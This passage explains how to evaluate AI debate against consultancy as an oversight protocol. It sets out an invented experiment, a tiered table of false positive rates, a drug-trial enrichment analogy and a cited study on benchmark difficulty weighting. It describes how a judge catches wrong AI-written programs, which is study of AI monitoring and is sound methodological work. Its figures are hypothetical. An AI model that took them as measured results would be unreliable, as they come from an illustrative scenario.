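In the invented experiment, the researcher deliberately concentrates on problems where debate can make a difference. Most everyday tasks are easier, so presenting the 5-point gain as what users should expect would exaggerate debate's practical value.

The same issue arises in drug trials. The US FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) covers trials that select patients in whom an effect is easier to detect. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, it prevents five per 100 patients when their risk is 20%, but only 0.5 per 100 when their risk is 2%. According to Contract Pharma's description of a draft of the guidance, choosing high-risk patients increases the absolute effect but not the relative one.

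Researchers can't assume that debate has the same relative effect at every level of difficulty, because a critic may be more useful at some levels than at others. They have to measure the effect in each tier and then weight the tiers by how often such tasks occur in practice. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference between two models on a benchmark is the average of their differences at each level of difficulty, so a different mix of questions can change its size or even reverse it. The same reasoning applies to the difference between two protocols.

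Suppose a company expects 80% of its tasks to be ones the AI nearly always solves. The researcher collects more verdicts from the top and bottom rows of the pilot grid and calculates what would happen on 1,000 of the company's tasks.

| Tier | Tasks | Wrong programs | False positive rate, consultancy → debate | Additional errors caught by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI nearly always right | 800 | 16 | 20% → 15% | 0.8 |
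| Mixed, easy for the judge | 80 | 32 | 8% → 4% | 1.3 |
| Mixed, hard for the judge | 80 | 40 | 30% → 20% | 4.0 |
| AI nearly always wrong | 40 | 38 | 40% → 37% | 1.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 126 | 26% → 20% | 7.2 |

Debate raises accuracy by only 0.7 points on this mix, about a seventh of its gain in the hard tier. But it cuts missed errors from 33 to 26 per 1,000 tasks, a reduction of more than a fifth. The reduction in missed errors is the more useful figure when a missed error has serious consequences.

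Testing hard problems is still worthwhile because an experiment on everyday tasks would be much less sensitive. A random sample of 440 programs from everyday tasks would contain only about 55 wrong ones, so the minimum detectable effect for the false positive rate would be about 17 points. The 440 programs in the hard tier include 220 wrong ones, which lowers the minimum detectable effect to about 8 points.

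However, hard problems can't reveal every drawback of a protocol. The table is based on the assumption that debate doesn't make the judge reject more right programs. The top tier has 784 right programs, so if debate raised the false negative rate there by 1 percentage point, the judge would reject about eight more of them. That would cancel out the accuracy gain from all four tiers. The researcher therefore also has to test right answers to easy problems. If 2% of the verdicts on them differ between the protocols, detecting a 1-point change takes about 1,570 programs, but these are easy to produce.

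When nobody knows how difficult the tasks will be in practice, Sun and colleagues suggest giving every part of the difficulty scale equal weight, because any other weighting could understate the average difference across the scale. Few benchmarks are close to evenly spread. Ten of the 25 they examined would need their questions to move by an average of at least a tenth of the scale to become so.

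They also prove a limit on how much an uneven mix can distort a comparison. For HumanEval, the average distance is 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1. If debate's gain changes by at most 2 points for every tenth of the scale, the gain measured on HumanEval is within 0.148 × 20 ≈ 3 points of the evenly weighted gain. That margin is large when the gain may be only a few points.

Reweighting can't make up for questions that a benchmark doesn't contain. HumanEval has no questions in one stretch of 16.5% of its difficulty range, and repeating the other questions wouldn't show how a protocol performs there. Sun and colleagues narrowed such gaps by having a language model rewrite existing questions until they reached the missing level of difficulty. Adding three new questions to each of eight benchmarks shrank the three largest gaps by a combined 21–39%. Human experts still had to review the new questions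 before adding them.
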